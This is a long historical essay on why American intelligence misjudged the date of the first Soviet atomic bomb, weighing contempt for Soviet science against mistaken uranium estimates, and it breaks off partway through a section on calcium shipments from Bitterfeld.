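# American underestimates of the Soviet atomic bomb and the surprise of Sputnik

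## What American intelligence predicted and what happened in 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at a test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, ending the monopoly the United States had held since 1945. American intelligence officers named the test Joe-1, after Joseph Stalin (its Soviet name was RDS-1). Five days before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had circulated a report giving mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable.

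Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear records at the National Security Archive, counts the shock of Joe-1 among the causes of NSC 68, the policy paper of April 1950 that called for massive military spending. The shock also damaged the office that had made the forecast. A new CIA director broke it into three smaller offices in late 1950, as Warner recounts in *Assessing the Soviet Threat* (1997). Writers have since often paired Joe-1 with Sputnik, the satellite of October 1957, as a lesson in the danger of looking down on a rival. That may be the right lesson, but it depends on what the forecasters wrote and on what grounds, which is less widely known.

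### The steps to a plutonium bomb

Joe-1 was a plutonium bomb, like the one the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it.

The work starts with mills that concentrate uranium ore. The poorer the ore, the more of it they must process. Chemists then turn the concentrate into uranium metal by heating it with a metal such as calcium or magnesium, which removes the other elements. The product must be extremely pure, because traces of some elements absorb the neutrons that the later steps depend on.

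The uranium metal goes into a reactor, which physicists of the 1940s called a pile. There it sits in a moderator, a material that slows neutrons. For ordinary uranium, the practical moderators were very pure graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen). When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some of them split more atoms and keep the reaction going. Atoms of the common kind of uranium absorb others and change into plutonium over the following days. A small pile is enough to show that the reaction works, but making kilograms of plutonium requires a far bigger production reactor that runs for months.

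Workers next dissolve the used metal and chemically separate out the plutonium, which makes up less than a thousandth of it. They work by remote control because the material is dangerously radioactive. The last step is to build the weapon. Reactor-made plutonium starts to fission too readily for the simple gun mechanism of the Hiroshima bomb, so designers surround a ball of it with explosive charges that squeeze it from all sides at once, a method called implosion.

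An intelligence analyst can look for traces of any of these steps. But the slowest step determines when the bomb is ready, and an analyst who can see only two of the steps has to guess at the rest.

### The estimates of 1946 to 1949

The Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which did the analysis for the CIA and its immediate predecessor from 1946 to 1950, was responsible for forecasting. Its main purpose was to combine what the State Department and the armed services knew into a single "national" judgment, so that the government would not miss another attack like Pearl Harbor because no one had combined the evidence. A small Nuclear Energy Group inside ORE followed Soviet work on the bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes the group's analysts as nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom came from the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, which built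 the American bomb during the war.

ORE gave its first estimate on 31 October 1946, in one paragraph of a paper about Soviet weapons in general. Its analysts thought the USSR might bring a bomb "to the stage of production at some time between 1950 and 1953" and could have a stockpile by 1956. They warned that such forecasts were "at best educated guesswork".

During 1947, American analysts pushed back their estimates of when the Soviets could have a bomb. On 1 June they worked out a worst case, in which the Soviets had a small pilot pile running and would match the American wartime pace from then on. Even then, "January 1950 represents the absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. In a memorandum of 15 December to Senator Bourke Hickenlooper and other members of Congress, the CIA called it "doubtful that the Russians can produce a bomb before 1953" and thought it "almost certain they cannot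 produce one before 1951". It declined to name a probable date. Northrup and Rock, who later wrote up the detection of Joe-1 for the CIA's journal, record one agency's director of intelligence complaining that so optimistic a finding was bound to lull its readers into a feeling of security.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which went to President Truman on 6 July, set out the forecast that lasted. In it the agency's director, Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and wrote that "the most probable date is believed to be mid-1953". He also told Truman that nothing received since December had changed the argument, that the analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience, and that they could not determine the exact state of the Soviet project.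 They had raised their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves and so expected more bombs by 1955, at most 20 if the first came in 1953 and at most 50 if it came in 1950. The memorandum does not make clear why the earliest date had moved from 1951 to mid-1950, or why the analysts could now estimate a probable date when they could not seven months before.

A new interagency body, the Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee, kept both dates in its estimate of 1 July 1949. R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote in a covering note that "positive reliable intelligence" now supported what had been educated guesses. The analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, and calculated that the Soviets could not fuel a bomb from heavy-water reactors alone before mid-1951. They had not heard even a low-grade rumour of graphite pure enough for a reactor. But they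 did not rule out a graphite reactor, and they had signs of a finished chemical plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium, so they kept mid-1950 as the earliest date. Arneson wondered whether the Soviets had built the plant before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done in the war.

The evidence was sound but misleading. Igor Kurchatov, who headed the Soviet project, had told Stalin in 1946 that they would use graphite because it was quicker, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. The committee had based its estimate on the slower heavy-water route, and Joe-1 took place two months after the estimate.

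The CIA repeated the two dates on 24 August and again on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion. The second paper, ORE's Intelligence Memorandum 225, gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, citing the Joint Committee's current estimate. The CIA (1994) reprinted it in a collection of its documents from the Truman years. On the same day as the memorandum, a panel of leading scientists wrote to the air force to confirm that a Soviet bomb had already gone off. Burr takes the memorandum as proof of how disengaged ORE's analysts were from scientific intelligence. But by his own account, the detection system was so secret that nobody without a need to know had even heard what the office running it did, so perhaps no one had told the analysts about the explosion.

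| Date of estimate | Earliest date | Most probable date | How much sooner the test came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | none (range runs to 1953) | 4 months before the range begins |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950, as a worst case | none | 4 months |
| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | none ("doubtful" before 1953) | 16 months before 1951; 3 years 4 months before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | 10 months; 3 years 10 months |
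| 1 July, 24 August and 20 September 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 | 10 months; 3 years 10 months |

Steury concludes that with analysis the projections became "more precise but less accurate". That is plainly true of the central date. The middle of the 1946 range was around the end of 1951, and two years of further study moved the expected date to mid-1953. The earliest date slipped to 1951 in the December 1947 memorandum but then came back to mid-1950, so on that measure the analysts recovered some of the accuracy they had lost. Neither date changed again before the Soviet test, which came less than fourteen months after Hillenkoetter wrote to Truman in July 1948.

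Popular accounts usually keep only one date. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999) says experts predicted a Soviet bomb "around 1952". That date appears in none of the CIA's estimates, though the *New York Times* had put it in a headline the day after Truman announced the test. Other accounts give only 1953. Leaving out mid-1950 makes the analysts look more certain than they were. It also makes their error look like a single large one, when the test came about ten months before the mid-1950 date and almost four years before the 1953 date. *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (Burr, 2019) gives a fairer summary, that the test came one to four years sooner than analysts had expected.

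### How air samples revealed the test

The Americans learned of Joe-1 by collecting its debris from the air. In September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, had made the air force responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The office that took on the work, AFOAT-1, tried out its methods at the American tests at Eniwetok atoll in the spring of 1948, where filter papers mounted on the outside of aircraft caught bomb debris well. By the spring of 1949 weather planes were carrying such filters on routine flights over the North Pacific. The work was always short of money, and Northrup and Rock describe repeated disputes with a defence research board that cut a request for $30 million first to $12 million and then to $6 million.

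On 3 September 1949 one of these planes, a WB-29, flew from Japan to Alaska. A filter paper exposed for three hours at 18,000 feet gave a reading of 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the 50 needed to raise an alert, and a second from the same flight gave 153. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. A chart left in the data centre from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test and 1953 as the most likely. The staff spent the Labor Day weekend watching the readings and sending up more planes.

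By 16 September the air force had flown 92 special missions and collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute. The contractor Tracerlab and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos analyzed the samples separately. Fission products decay at different known rates, so the chemists could use their proportions to date the explosion to the last days of August. The debris also showed that the bomb had used plutonium. During this work the research board, on the advice of a panel it had formed in the spring, ordered an end to spending on the system, and AFOAT-1 had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

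Hillenkoetter had already alerted Truman. In the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), dated 9 September, the director listed an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes of the radioactivity, ahead of volcanoes and gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, preferred to believe that a Soviet reactor had blown up. According to the historian Houghton, both Johnson and Truman still had doubts after the scientific panel endorsed the finding. Truman nevertheless told the public on 23 September. The announcement probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who had meant to keep the test secret and did not know that Washington could detect one.

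### An error of "a few months"

On 17 October 1949 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress, questioned Hillenkoetter in a closed session. "I don't think we were taken by surprise", he said, and put the mistake at a few months, measuring from mid-1950. Later in the session the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, read aloud from the 1949 estimates, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate" and saw no assurance that the country would have an adequate intelligence organisation in the future either. Representative Chester Holifield was more forgiving, and said that one could not order intelligence out of Russia the way one orders groceries. Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviets could have found the best way to make a bomb without help. Hillenkoetter cited the high proficiency of Soviet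 science and, as Houghton records, warned that anyone who thought Russian scientists were "dumb or something" was fooling themselves.

Hillenkoetter was not the only official to use the date that made the forecast look more accurate. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said in a speech on 12 October that the Russians were several months ahead of the chiefs' earliest estimates, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Defence Against Atomic Attack*. A week after the hearing, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949), a revision of ORE's Memorandum 225, compared the explosion with the earliest possible date of mid-1950 and left out mid-1953. Popular writers have since left out the mid-1950 date instead.

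The "few months" defence is weaker than it sounds, even on its own terms. Events often fall before or after a good forecaster's most probable date, which is only a best guess, but an earliest possible date is meant as a limit. The analysts had called a bomb by mid-1950 only remotely possible, which left almost no room for one in August 1949. Missing that limit by ten months is arguably the more serious of the two errors, because it means the analysts had something wrong about the Soviet programme and were not merely unlucky with the timing.

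The September version of Memorandum 225 assumed that the Soviets had at least one low-power pile, and described production reactors as probably still "in the process of design and/or construction". The October version, reasoning backwards from the explosion, concluded that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948. The September estimate of Soviet progress towards making plutonium was therefore at least eleven months out of date. On 29 September Willard Machle, who ran scientific intelligence at the CIA, wrote to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure" of conventional intelligence.

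### Rival explanations

The best-known explanation is that the forecasters were condescending, judging the Soviet pace by their low opinion of Soviet scientists, factories and government instead of by evidence about the programme. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, is the usual example. Another possibility is that they reasoned competently from the false premise that the Soviets had too little usable uranium to move quickly. Steury points to ORE's use of the American timetable to interpret its fragmentary evidence about the Soviets. This would be a case of mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will proceed as one's own side did. Another view is that Soviet secrecy left little evidence to find, and that weak organisation and the forecasters' own motives kept them from using it well.

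These explanations can overlap, and some could apply to Groves but not to ORE. Whether American intelligence failed to foresee Sputnik at all has to be tested separately.

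## The view that contempt for Soviet science and industry caused the error

Many Americans of the 1940s, including some in high office, doubted that the Soviet Union could build anything complicated. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, makes the fullest case that this low opinion caused the forecasting error. On his account, American leaders thought Soviet science substandard, assumed it could not produce a bomb before the mid-1950s, and therefore put little effort into learning how the Soviet project was going. If he is right, contempt both made the forecast dates too late and held back the intelligence work that might have corrected them.

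The low opinion of Soviet science and industry combined three beliefs: that Soviet scientists were second-rate, that Soviet industry could not build the plants, and that a dictatorship that told its biologists what to believe could not do modern physics. People who held one of these beliefs did not always hold the others. General Groves, for example, doubted Soviet factories far more than Soviet physicists.

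### The suitcase joke and "those Asiatics"

Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project and later directed research at the Pentagon, is the best-known witness to the low opinion of Soviet scientists. In his 1970 memoir, which Houghton quotes at length, he wrote that Russia had seemed "as mysterious and remote as the other side of the moon" and hardly more productive of new ideas. The one Russian innovation Westerners had heard of, he wrote, was a tractor with two seats, useful mainly for courting on collective farms. He also recalled a joke of the time that Americans need not fear Soviet agents smuggling atomic bombs into their cities in suitcases, because the Soviets had not yet perfected the suitcase.

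Major General John Medaris, who commanded the army's missile agency in the 1950s, wrote in 1960 that until Sputnik it had been fashionable to think of Soviet scientists as "retarded folk" who owed any success to a few captured Germans.

These accounts are good evidence of American contempt but weaker evidence that it shaped the forecasts. York and Medaris wrote after the Soviets had proved the forecasts wrong, and neither had made the estimates. York also conceded that Soviet secrecy had left him and the government with too little information to judge Soviet science properly, so people may have joked about it because they knew so little.

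In his dissertation, Houghton links President Truman's remark about "those Asiatics" to Truman's belief, before the Soviet test, that the Soviets would never match the American achievement. But Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, has Truman saying it in 1949, when he heard that they had. The dissertation cites York's memoir and a later history by Richard Rhodes, neither of which is a record from the time. Truman may well have made the remark, but the exact words and the occasion are uncertain.

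Soon after he left office in 1953, Truman told the reporter Robert Nixon that he was not convinced the Russians had the "know-how" to make the bomb's complicated mechanism work, or that they had a bomb at all. Time's *Ex-Presidents* noted that as president he had announced one Soviet atomic explosion himself and two more through his press secretary. The congressional atomic energy committee replied to him that a board of leading physicists had examined the evidence and agreed unanimously. Truman's comments to Nixon support the contempt view better than the remark about Asiatics does, because he still held this opinion after more than three years of evidence against it.

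Houghton finds the same stubbornness in the closed hearing of October 1949. By his count, the committee and the CIA's director discussed six explanations for the early bomb, including spies, captured Germans and foreign uranium, none of which was the ability of Soviet scientists. This is slightly weaker evidence than he suggests, because some of the explanations were partly true. The Soviets did have agents inside the Manhattan Project.

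### Groves and the industrialists

Groves had spent the war building factories for the atomic bomb, and he judged the Soviet Union mainly by what he believed its factories could do. He began asking American companies about Soviet industry before the war ended. On 21 May 1945 he telephoned a Mr Read at DuPont, the company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Read drew on DuPont's experience of building an ammonia plant in Moscow, where the mechanics "were so poor that they allowed machinery to pound itself to death".

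On 1 June four more executives appeared before the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists planning postwar nuclear policy. Groves also attended. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked each executive how long the Soviets would need to reproduce what his company had built. Houghton reports the answers below. The electromagnetic and gas diffusion plants used two different methods to separate the scarce, easily split kind of uranium from the common kind. The scarce kind can fuel a bomb without plutonium.

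| Executive | Plant | Time the Soviets would need | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, DuPont | One like Hanford | They would not "live long enough", even with the blueprints | Bad mechanics; too few men able to build or run it |
| Walter Carpenter, president of DuPont | One like Hanford | At least four or five years, given the basic plans | Shortage of skilled labour, technicians and production facilities; DuPont had needed 10,000 to 15,000 other firms |
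| James White, president of Tennessee Eastman | His company's plant in Tennessee | No figure; doubted they could do it | Not enough precision; special ceramics, vacuum tubes and stainless steels |
| George Bucher, president of Westinghouse | Electromagnetic | Nine months for a pilot plant with German help; at least three years for full operation | Great numbers of spare parts and very accurate tools |
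| James Rafferty, vice president of Union Carbide | Gas diffusion | Ten years unaided; at least three with the American secrets | Too few experimental engineers; five years for the filtering barriers alone |

Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident with each witness that the Soviets would need more than a decade, though it is hard to see why. Only Read, who was exaggerating for effect, gave a figure above ten years, and Rafferty's ten years was for a plant that a plutonium bomb does not need. Carpenter's estimate was the one that mattered for Joe-1. His lower figure, four years from June 1945, pointed to June 1949. The CIA later worked out that at least one Soviet production reactor must have been running by about October 1948, so Carpenter's lower figure was less than a year too long for that part of the job.

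In the autumn Groves gave three forecasts of his own, which Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, has traced to the records of the meetings:

- On 28 September, in the secretary of war's office, he allowed the Soviets three years for the science, assuming efficient management and German help, and five years of major effort for the industrial problems. At a normal peacetime pace the whole job would take seven to ten years.
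- On 9 October he told a House committee that another powerful country would need five to twenty years, depending on how "all-out" it went and how far it "threw security to the winds".
- On 29 November he told a Senate committee that if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy they would succeed "probably within 15 to 20 years — more likely the latter".

Writers usually quote Groves's twenty-year forecast without its condition, which was that the country insisted on secrecy. He believed that secrecy slows a project down. His shortest forecast, five years, would have put a Soviet bomb in 1950, which is close to right. The Soviets did make an all-out effort, but they also kept the work secret, and Groves does not seem to have allowed for that combination.

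By 1948 he had dropped most of the qualifications. In the *Saturday Evening Post* that June, he wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. He said the gas diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had alone taken 12,000 construction drawings. Those for the rest of the site would cover about 500 acres, and all the drawings together would weigh more than 230 tons. Soviet scientists, he wrote, would "waste a couple of years searching suspiciously for a gimmick in the plans".

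Groves did substitute a guess about national character for evidence here, but he did not think the physics was beyond the Soviets. Elsewhere in the same article, he wrote that ten graduate students, led by one or two very able scientists of the kind found in any major country, could have compiled the account of the project that the American government published in 1945.

Others shared Groves's view of Soviet industry. On 9 November 1947 Hanson Baldwin, the military editor of the *New York Times*, who had close contacts in the defence establishment, reported what he called the best American opinion, which was that the Soviets, like most countries, had the theory but lacked the engineers, machine tools and electric power. Baldwin cited the "relatively low productivity of the Russian worker". He thought the Soviets could not concentrate enough effort on a bomb unless they were to "neglect dangerously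 other major developments". He added that "responsible Government authorities" had reassessed the danger and that some of the urgency of 1945 had gone.

Five weeks later the CIA told members of Congress that a Soviet bomb before 1953 was doubtful. Baldwin's article is probably the best evidence that some of the people who set the official dates, or at least people who talked to them, had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

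### Whether a dictatorship could do physics

Americans also had a political reason to expect the Soviets to be slow to build a bomb. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet botanist, rejected genetics as contrary to Marxism, and the leadership backed him. In 1940 he replaced Nikolai Vavilov, the country's most eminent geneticist, as head of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute, and Vavilov later died in prison. American biologists began writing about the case as the war ended, and people soon asked whether the same thing would happen to physics.

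Lewis Feuer, a former Marxist who taught at Vassar College, argued in April 1949 that Marxist doctrine had already held back Soviet physics. Soviet philosophers had attacked Einstein's relativity as "idealistic" for about 25 years, and Feuer thought physicists had lost much of that time before they found Marxist phrases to justify it. He also cited Lysenko's dictum that "genuine science is the enemy of accident". Quantum physics, on which atomic work depends, predicts probabilities, so by Lysenko's standard it is not genuine science. Feuer concluded that a physicist sometimes cannot satisfy both the facts and the doctrine, and that this perhaps explained part of the Soviet lag in atomic energy.

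Others had made a broader version of the argument years before. Stimson said in August 1945 that people living under oppression could not be as mentally alert as those in a free country. When senators challenged Groves's forecast that November, he said he might be wrong "in the other direction" and that the Soviets could take forty or fifty years. Acquaintances who had visited the Soviet Union had told him that its system would never produce "men with courage enough to go in and make the mistakes" that such work requires.

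Vannevar Bush, who had run American scientific research during the war, made the most careful version of the argument in *Modern Arms and Free Men* (1949). Bush wrote that an official who must follow the party line cannot tolerate independent thought, and that a young scientist in such a system has to send an idea up through a dozen levels of command. A young scientist in the Manhattan Project could talk it over with people who understood it.

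The campaign reached physics too late to have caused the error. The CIA had settled on mid-1953 as the likely date of the first Soviet bomb by July 1948. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported in December 1948 that the campaign had reached atomic physicists, and it devoted its May 1949 issue to the subject. Even in that issue, the editors admitted that Soviet science had long looked like "a happy island of free thought", with funding that many Western scientists envied.

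The broader argument came early enough to have contributed to the error, but it does not imply a late date for the Soviet atomic bomb. Bush claimed that dictatorships do badly in "pioneering fields". A plutonium bomb was a pioneering project in 1943, but after Nagasaki everybody knew it could work. Bush also saw the advantages of dictatorship more clearly than Groves did, writing of the Soviets that "their tight dictatorship can order effort, no matter how much it hurts". He nonetheless told his readers that it would be years before the Soviets caught up. His book came out in 1949, the year of the first Soviet test, Joe-1, and Bush chaired the panel that confirmed it.

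### The comparison with the German bomb

Insults do not prove that contempt changed anyone's estimate. Houghton makes the stronger argument that many of the same people had recently overestimated a country they admired.

American physicists had learned much of their subject from Germans, and in 1942 they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Houghton's later book describes the thought of German superiority as driving them "almost to panic". In 1943 the government put Groves in charge of atomic intelligence, with wide powers. Scientists and soldiers of his Alsos mission followed the Allied armies into Europe, and papers they captured at Strasbourg in late 1944 showed that Germany was years away from a bomb. So the Americans had overestimated Germany, whose science they respected, which was the opposite of their error about the Soviet Union, whose science they did not respect.

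In December 1949 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, wrote to the *New York Times* about a captured letter of July 1943, in which a German official assured Hermann Göring that the Americans could not "have a surprise in store for us". Goudsmit thought that Americans were making the same fatal mistake by insisting that Russia must have stolen the bomb.

But admiration is only one possible reason for the German overestimate. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Book Review Roundtable*, discuss Houghton's *The Nuclear Spies*, whose main thesis is about how the government organised intelligence. Joshua Rovner, one of the reviewers, points out that in wartime a false alarm about a German bomb did little harm, while missing a real one could have been catastrophic. Groves and others therefore played down signs that Germany had no serious programme. Cautious people would have done that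 whatever they thought of German physics. Nancy Gallagher, another reviewer, agrees with Houghton that admiration predisposed Groves's team to think Germany was ahead, so both caution and admiration may have contributed.

Japan fits the theory less well, and Houghton mentions it only in a footnote. American scientists greatly respected their Japanese colleagues, yet American intelligence made no major effort to follow Japanese atomic work. It assumed that Japan lacked the raw materials, the industry and enough physicists to build a bomb, and it had seen no sign of Japanese interest in one. Respect for a country's scientists was therefore not enough to cause alarm. Officials' beliefs about ore and factories seem to have mattered more, and Groves also cited these factors to explain his forecast for the Soviet Union.

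### What Stalin could extract by force

Gordin agrees that Groves had a poor opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists, but does not think this caused his error. Soviet scientists had begun work on the physics in the middle of the war, and it was never the main obstacle. As Groves had predicted, a shortage of uranium, run-down heavy industry and the competing needs of the civilian economy slowed them most. He understood these problems better than many of the physicists whose shorter forecasts turned out to be closer.

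Gordin argues that Groves failed to account for Stalin. An ordinary government with a ruined economy could not have put the bomb first while its people went without, searched Central Asia for uranium and kept a huge army mobilised. Stalin could do all of this without facing unrest, and he could also take factories from central and eastern Europe to supply the chemical industry that the project needed. Groves had considered only what the Soviet economy could manage in normal circumstances. Baldwin had made the same assumption when he wrote that the Soviets would have to neglect other things dangerously, and treated this as decisive.

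A secret War Department study from the same winter supports Gordin. In *Relative Technological Achievements in Weapon Characteristics in USSR and USA*, the physicist William Shockley (1946), who later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, compared the dates on which the two countries reached the same performance. American fighters, for instance, reached 300 miles an hour in mid-1937 and Soviet fighters in early 1938, a lag of half a year. Shockley concluded that the Soviets would be no more than three years behind in technologies such as aircraft, tanks and guns, and he found them ahead in anti-tank guns. He put their total war production in 1944 at about 40 per cent of the American figure. So contempt was not universal in Washington, and anyone with the right clearance could have read a fair account of Soviet engineering within months of Groves's testimony.

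Shockley was much less impressed by Soviet oil refining. He thought the Soviets would need five to ten years to reach the American level, and that they took two to three times as long as the Americans to get a refinery running. One plant the Americans shipped in August 1943 was still not working properly in January 1946. Refining is a better guide than tank production to whether a country can build the chemical plants a bomb requires, so Read's story about the ammonia works did not rest on prejudice alone.

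But Shockley's informant, an engineer named Herman Dunn who had worked in the Soviet Union, gave a warning with the figures. He said the Soviets had been content to import refining technology and had probably never tried to lead in it, so their record might cause Americans to underestimate what they could do if they gave the work first priority. Dunn's warning, which came three and a half years before Joe-1, is close to Gordin's point.

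Even the refinery figures give a much earlier date than Groves's. Carpenter had said that DuPont took 27 months to complete Hanford from the basic plans. At two to three times that, a Soviet plant begun in August 1945 would have taken 54 to 81 months and been finished between early 1950 and the spring of 1952. This rough estimate leaves out the time needed to find ore and design a bomb, but Groves's "more likely" date was 1965. Weak industry can explain part of the gap and his assumption about secrecy some more, but the rest is difficult to explain unless he also had a low opinion of the people involved.

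Houghton sometimes calls it contempt, but in his 2014 article he describes Groves's mistake as "a classic case of mirror-imaging". The two errors are easy to combine, since someone who thinks that a bomb can only be made with plants like Hanford and Oak Ridge, and that the Soviets are bad at building such plants, will predict a very late date for the Soviet bomb.

### Whether the CIA's analysts shared Groves's opinion

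Groves did not write the official estimates, and the dates in them suggest that ORE's analysts did not adopt his opinions, although many had worked under him in the war. In October 1946, less than a year after Groves had told the Senate that twenty years was likely, ORE gave a range of 1950 to 1953. Groves and the CIA also gave different dates within weeks of each other in the summer of 1948. Groves told magazine readers that the Soviets could not build a bomb in under a decade, which means 1955 at the earliest if he was counting from the end of the war. The CIA's most probable date was mid-1953.

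The analysts' date of mid-1953, however, falls within the range Groves forecast in private in September 1945, which was seven to ten years, or 1952 to 1955. The analysts may have inherited his figure, or both may have reached it by starting from American experience. The surviving papers do not show which. Either way, their date matches the forecast in which Groves reasoned through the stages of the work, not his later remarks about twenty or fifty years.

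The analysts' stated reasons also differ in kind from his. In 1946, as Steury quotes them, they said they had started from "existing Soviet scientific and industrial capabilities" and from the past performance of Soviet scientists and of Germans under Soviet control. A low opinion of Soviet science could have influenced them without being recorded, since officials seldom put their prejudices into estimates. But the memorandum that the CIA sent Truman in July 1948 contains nothing disparaging about Soviet science. It does include a report that Stalin had been badly worried in mid-1947 by how slowly the work was going. Expecting a late bomb partly because of such a report may be a mistake, but it is not condescending.

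Henry Lowenhaupt, who had moved from Groves's section to the CIA, blamed hubris for his colleagues' failure to act on reports from a German chemical works. Those reports implied that the Soviets were preparing to make far more uranium metal than the analysts believed they had ore for. The analysts had trusted their own estimate of Soviet uranium reserves too much, a mistake they could have made even if they respected Soviet physicists. Lowenhaupt's charge therefore supports Houghton less than it seems to.

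## The view that a false premise about uranium caused the error

American analysts believed that the Soviet Union had very little uranium, which a country needs to build an atomic bomb. Steury's account of the forecast centres on this belief and draws partly on a 1997 article by Charles Ziegler, an anthropologist who studied atomic intelligence. On this account, the analysts could have respected Soviet scientists and still been wrong, because they based their forecast on a figure for Soviet ore. The figure came from seemingly solid geology, and they refused to give it up when better evidence arrived.

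The estimate of Soviet uranium was certainly much too low. It is less clear whether this error led analysts to predict the first Soviet bomb for mid-1953, because a first bomb takes far less uranium than they thought the Soviets already had.

### Why the analysts measured ore

The analysts at ORE had hoped to follow the Soviet project through published papers, with secret reports to fill the gaps. But open discussion of atomic energy had stopped in the Soviet Union during the war, and by March 1948 the CIA was receiving field reports that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out. Steury explains that the analysts therefore turned to things they could estimate from a distance, such as industrial capacity, the size of plants and the supply of uranium.

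Uranium looked like the best of these. Every bomb starts with it, and geologists had surveyed much of the ground before the war. Analysts could also estimate ore supplies without judging the scientists' talent. Houghton observes that a military analyst can count tanks, while scientific intelligence usually has to start from a general view of what a nation's scientists can do. Ore gave atomic analysts something closer to a physical count. The method had also worked before. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, an intelligence officer recalls how accurate a wartime estimate of output from the Joachimsthal mines in Czechoslovakia proved, though it relied on aerial photographs taken a year apart.

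The Americans had good reasons to expect a Soviet uranium shortage. In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy up uranium abroad, mainly in the Belgian Congo, and it soon controlled most of the rich ore then known. Some of that ore was more than half uranium, while the Soviets often had to work with ore of 1 or 2 per cent. Steury and Gordin both accept that this was a real handicap.

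But a country with only poor ore can still get uranium, though it is more expensive. To get 100 tons of uranium, a country needs about 200 tons of ore that is half uranium, or 5,000 to 10,000 tons of ore at 1 to 2 per cent, before any losses. The poorer ore requires many more miners and bigger mills, which a government can provide if it cares enough. Ore at 1 per cent was also not poor by the standard Americans applied at home. When the USGS, the American government's geological survey, later added up known American reserves, it counted ore with as little as 0.1 per cent uranium. It found 2,800 tons of uranium, leaving out several districts, which is not much more than the 2,200 tons that the CIA's analysts thought the Soviets had in the ground in 1947.

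The British were more open about their uncertainty. In an early postwar survey reproduced by History Commons, British officials admitted they did not know how much a uranium shortage might limit Soviet bomb production. They also reported that their estimates of the world's ore had changed greatly since their previous survey, which should have been a warning about the whole method.

### Export controls

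The second half of the premise was that the West could deny the Soviets the equipment they lacked. In April 1946 the Americans put vacuum pumps on a list of controlled exports, which stopped an order that Amtorg, the Soviet trading organisation in New York, had just placed. In 1947 the American command in Europe cut off shipments of pumps and heat-resistant steel to the Soviet zone of Germany.

Steury writes that such restrictions ran from April 1946 under COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls, but those countries did not set up COCOM until the end of 1949. The mistake probably comes from Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* (1973), which calls the 1946 list the "COCOM" list, in quotation marks, but makes clear that it was American. The difference matters because one country's list does not stop a buyer from getting the same goods from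 another country.

The American list also had gaps. Soviet buyers whose leader arrived in the United States in December 1946 bought about $3 million of goods that American analysts later thought were for the atomic programme. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* (1967) says the goods included the machinery for a complete plant to extract radium from uranium ore waste.

Yet in a report of 17 March 1948, CIA analysts assumed that the controls were working, and judged that Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory equipment. Steury thinks confidence in the controls probably explains why ORE postponed its expected date for a Soviet bomb to 1953. He may be right, but the analysts did not give this reason. Lowenhaupt, who helped to apply the controls, called it "problematical" whether they had slowed the Soviets at all.

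### The calcium works at Bitterfeld

The best evidence that the Soviets expected to have plenty of uranium came from a former I. G. Farben chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. The engineer mistakenly thought that calcium served to slow something down in atomic work, but the analysts knew that a German company called Auer had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war. Auer's chief uranium specialist, Nikolaus Riehl, was by then working for the Soviets.

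By mid-January 1947 other engineers had confirmed the report, and the Soviet order turned out to be for 30 tons of calcium a month, distilled to remove impurities. Lowenhaupt and his colleagues looked for an innocent explanation. During the war the makers of radio tubes had bought about 5 tons of calcium a month from Bitterfeld, but it was only 95 per cent pure. German railways had used calcium alloys in bearings, and the armed forces had used a calcium compound to fill balloons. Nobody in German industry had needed distilled calcium on anything like this scale.

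American companies made only three to five tons of calcium a year for non-atomic uses. The Soviet order came to 360 tons a year, at least 70 times as much. Steury gives three to five tons as total American production, but the true total was higher because Union Carbide sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission.

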